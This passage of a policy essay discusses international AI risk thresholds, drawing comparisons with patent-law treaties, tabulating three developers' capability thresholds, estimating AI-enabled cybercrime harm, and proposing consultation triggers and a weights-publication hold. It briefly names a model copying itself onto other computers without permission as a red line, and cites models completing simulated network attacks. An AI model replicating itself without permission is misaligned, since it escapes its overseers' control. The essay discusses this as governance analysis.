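| Gain for reluctant countries | One examination for several markets | Trade concessions | Mostly cheaper processing | None agreed, though access to chips and models is possible |
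| Who interprets the standard | The EPO and its boards of appeal | World Trade Organization panels | No body with enough authority | Nobody |
| Enforcement | The EPO applies the standard itself | Trade sanctions | Never settled | None |
| Experience with the standard | Decades of national patent law | Decades of national patent law | Long for machines, short for software and genes | A few years of company frameworks |

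An AI threshold would start with most of the SPLT's disadvantages. Its main advantage is that the United States has chips and models that other countries want, and could offer governments more reliable access to them in return for accepting a threshold. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Keeping those controls would rule out the most obvious concession to China, the country whose agreement matters most.

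### What developers' thresholds have in common

Negotiators could start from the thresholds that developers have written for themselves. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording of three companies' thresholds as it stood in July 2026.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, lower level | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | Automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws |
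| Cyberattacks, upper level | None | None | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out a novel attack given only a general goal |
| Biology, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use potentially catastrophic weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
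| Biology, upper level | Significantly helps expert-backed teams to cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19 | None | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis unaided |
| Automated AI research | Doubles the rate of AI progress, plausibly through automation | Makes AI progress "substantially" faster than in the past | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

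The lower biology thresholds are close enough for a common text, but their similar wording may overstate how much the companies agree. Anthropic has said that "many models already" pass its upper biology threshold if it is taken literally, and that it will probably revise the wording. On cyberattacks, the companies' rules have led to different responses. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" in April 2026 and introduced extra safeguards after the model completed a simulated 32-step network attack in two of ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs, but no threshold in Anthropic's framework applied.

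The problem has since moved to the upper level. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, a level for which the other two companies had no equivalent in July. The strongest models are now at this level, but governments looking for a common definition of it would have only one company's wording to start from.

Two of the definitions for AI research amount to the same extra progress. A company that progresses at twice the usual rate for a year gains (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 extra months of progress, and one that progresses at five times the usual rate for three months gains (5 − 1) × 3 = 12. Anterola and colleagues propose the second definition as a common minimum, arguing that every company should be able to accept it because reaching it takes a more capable model. They measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview scored 16 points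 more than a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier, which is about 2.7 times the earlier trend and well below the proposed minimum.

This method tends to select the most permissive rule. A company that doubled its rate of progress for two years would gain 24 extra months of progress without ever reaching the fivefold threshold. The measure also detects faster progress only after the more capable model exists.

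### Putting a price on a hacking model

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues try to express different thresholds in the same unit, expected harm in dollars per year. They divide cybercrime into ten types of attack and, for each, multiply the number of attempts (N) by the chance of success (P) and the damage per success (h).

One type is ransomware and similar attacks on large companies. They assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of damage from each success. A model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would increase attempts by 10 percent, and 60 percent of the extra attempts would succeed, the same proportion as in the simulated attack. The added harm is:

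0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Across all ten types, the added harm totals $67.9 billion if the model is offered as a public online service. The total doubles if the developer publishes the weights and falls to about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers have access. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what a public service allows.

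Modest changes to these illustrative inputs have large effects. The table recalculates the harm from attacks on large companies under two other assumptions.

| Assumption | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Only the extra attempts count, and 60 percent succeed | $12 billion |
| Existing attackers also improve, from 50 to 60 percent success | $32 billion |
| Only the extra attempts count, and 8.4 percent succeed | $1.7 billion |

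The 8.4 percent comes from the same paper, which also estimates the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of each stage of an attack. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge but do not resolve the gap between their two estimates. A government with a limit of $5 billion for this type of attack would accept the model on the lowest figure and refuse it on the others. The formula helps locate such disagreements, but it is not yet reliable enough to decide whether a model has crossed a legal limit.

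The paper's proposed minimum for cyberattacks is based on a simulated attack rather than a dollar amount. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole attack. To guard against a lucky run, the paper requires the lower end of the confidence interval (the range of true success rates consistent with the result) to be above zero. This adds no protection, because a single success always puts the lower end above zero. A better rule would require the lower end to be above 5 percent, which would take three successes in ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview would have met that rule in April, but GPT-5.5 would not have.

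The chosen test also becomes outdated quickly. In February 2026 the best models never completed the simulated attack. By December, OpenAI's latest models had beaten a harder network in every completed run. Anterola and colleagues propose levels above their minimum, which governments would already need.

### Why biology has no common number yet

The same formula breaks down for biological weapons because none of its three terms can be estimated from a record of similar events. Cybercrime produces thousands of incidents a year, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have to ask experts how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to succeed, and they cannot check the answers against experience.

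Existing tests also work best on the wrong stages of an attack. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Models already do very well on questions about planning, but the hardest stages need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Suppose a novice has a 50 percent chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1 percent chance of completing everything else. The overall chance of success is 0.5 percent. Perfect advice on planning would raise it only to 1 percent, while help that raised the chance of completing the other stages to 10 percent would bring it to 5 percent.

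The physical stages may be easier to pass than a simple calculation implies, because an attacker who fails at one way of obtaining or spreading a pathogen may try another. Automated laboratories and AI tools for designing biological molecules could also make these stages easier.

Trials with human volunteers come closer to measuring the whole process. In Anthropic's trials, volunteers with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as those without it, and volunteers with help from Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was judged slightly less helpful. The samples were small, Anthropic published no confidence intervals, and outsiders could not repeat the trials. No biology test yet covers the whole process, has the trust of several developers, and leaves room for models to improve. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe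 what a biological threshold should look like but decline to set one.

Without a number, governments would have to base any early limit on judgement, and they should say so. The lack of a number does not show that the risk is low.

### Agreeing later, now or never

Supporters of agreeing on procedure first can argue that the science is too unsettled for common thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. The EU's Code of Practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods without defining them. Engineers can estimate the chance of a nuclear accident partly because they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, which is much harder to do for a general-purpose AI model. Setting a threshold too early could lock a bad method into law, as Reichman and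 Dreyfuss feared for patents.

Patent law is a less encouraging precedent for moving from procedure to substance, because governments have not resumed negotiating the SPLT two decades after it stalled. A "procedure first" plan needs a date or an event that reopens the question of substance. Otherwise, countries that prefer no threshold can keep asking for more evidence.

Others want minimum limits immediately. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025, urged governments to reach a political agreement on prohibited uses or behaviors of AI by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organizations signed it, according to the OECD. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also called for international red lines in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). With less than four weeks until the deadline, governments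 have not agreed on any red lines.

The UN's latest timetable looks more procedural. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he emphasized a shared understanding of the risks, credible evaluations, and openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could do all of this without agreeing on any red lines.

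A red line does not always need a numerical threshold. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between scientists, would require developers to show convincingly that their models will not cross the lines, which puts the burden of uncertainty on the company creating the risk. But someone still has to decide what counts as convincing, and the SPLT had no body like the EPO to make such decisions. Red lines would be most useful for a few outcomes that nearly every government already rejects, such as a model copying itself onto other computers without permission.

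Amodei proposes national legislation for the United States that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. These requirements are mostly procedural. The legislation would also let the government block dangerous training and would limit how quickly AI can improve itself, perhaps by making a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. The waiting period is a substantive rule, but officials could enforce it without estimating expected harm. They would still have to define "much stronger".

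Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Even if Congress adopted them, they would become an international threshold only if other countries copied them, much as countries have copied one another's patent rules. That could happen quickly if the rules covered most leading developers, but developers in China would remain outside them.

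The US government rejects common limits. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the assembly in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The broader argument for letting each country set its own thresholds, like Reichman and Dreyfuss's argument for varied patent laws, depends on governments being able to correct their mistakes. It is therefore strong for local services but weak for downloadable model weights, which a government can't recall once people have copied them.

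Supporters of immediate limits are right about the pace of AI. TRIPS took almost eight years to negotiate, and a cyber threshold based on the best test of February 2026 would have been out of date by December. But urgency alone does not persuade governments to accept an agreement they expect to lose from. Governments reached agreement on TRIPS through trade concessions and sanctions, which supporters of red lines have so far not offered.

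### Consultation without a fixed outcome

Governments could agree that they must consult one another when certain evidence emerges, but not that they must refuse a model. This would go further than procedure alone but stop short of a common limit. The Espoo Convention of 1991 sets a similar rule for environmental harm. A country planning a project that is likely to cause significant harm across a border must notify its neighbors, share an assessment and consult them. It must take their views into account, but it makes the final decision.

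If countries disagree about whether harm is likely, they can put the question to an expert inquiry. In 2006 an inquiry found that a shipping canal in Ukraine's part of the Danube delta was likely to cause significant environmental harm in Romania. The finding gave Romania a right to be consulted but did not make Ukraine abandon the canal.

For AI, the triggers might look like this. The levels are suggestions and do not come from any existing agreement.

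| Area | Evidence that would trigger consultation |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | At least three successes in ten runs on the hardest common network test |
| Biology | Two institutes independently cannot rule out a large increase in a novice's chance of completing the laboratory stages |
| Automated AI research | Progress at twice the earlier trend for at least three months |
| Downloadable weights | A plan to publish a model that has met any other trigger |

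These consultation triggers can be more sensitive than a threshold for refusal because false alarms do less harm. Suppose a trigger identifies ten models, only two of which are dangerous. Holding eight unnecessary meetings is less harmful than banning eight safe models. Claude Mythos Preview would have met the trigger for AI research, even though it fell far short of the fivefold minimum. Governments could have discussed the faster progress without first agreeing that it was unacceptable.

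The consultation could take 30 days, the same as the longest period of early access that developers may voluntarily give the US government:

1. Within two days of confirming the evidence, the government that holds it notifies the others.
2. By day 10, the developer explains who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and whether it plans to publish the weights.
3. By day 14, the governments meet, and any of them can request another test.
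4. By day 30, each government publishes its decision and reasons, leaving out dangerous details. The consultation then ends, whether or not they agree.

The developer's own tests should count as evidence, so that consultation can begin before release. If governments had to wait for a public institute to publish its results, customers would often be using the model before consultation began.

Like other ways of sharing evidence, consultation would not remove a country's incentive to accept a model that does most of its damage abroad. A developer could also publish the model's weights on day 3 of the consultation, making the rest of the process pointless.

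Governments should therefore add one firm rule that developers may not publish the weights of a model under consultation until the 30 days are over. This requires a little substantive agreement, because every member would have to restrict such releases for a month. The rule would not determine whether the release could go ahead afterward. Supporters of open models could reasonably object to the delay, but it would apply only to models that had met a trigger, and a month is short compared with the permanent effects of publication.

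### When a trigger should become a threshold

The decisions that governments publish after each consultation would show whether they were ready for a common threshold. If nearly all of them demanded the same safeguard in eight of ten cases, making it compulsory would change little for most governments and would require the rest to adopt it. If they split evenly each time, a treaty conference would probably repeat the deadlock at WIPO.

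A common threshold would require more than similar decisions. Institutes would also need a test that gave consistent results, and members would need a body that could update it. Countries that expected to lose from the threshold would need something in return, such as access to models, help with cyber defense or a share of computing power. Negotiators should make that offer at the start, since supporters of the Substantive Patent Law Treaty (SPLT) had little to offer when opposition grew.

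The threshold should expire after a year unless members renew or replace it. This would address much of the worry about locking a bad rule into law, but it would also give a reluctant government a yearly chance to weaken the rule. Members could reduce that risk by keeping the old threshold in force for six more months while they negotiated.

Cyberattacks are the best candidate for an early threshold because institutes can already run repeatable tests and compare the results with real incidents. Biological weapons may need a different approach because the potential harm is greater and the measurements are worse. Waiting for a reliable threshold could mean waiting until after an attack. Governments could instead agree to require specified safeguards on any model if nobody can rule out that it would seriously help someone with a biological weapon, and relax the rule if better tests show that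 it is unnecessary.
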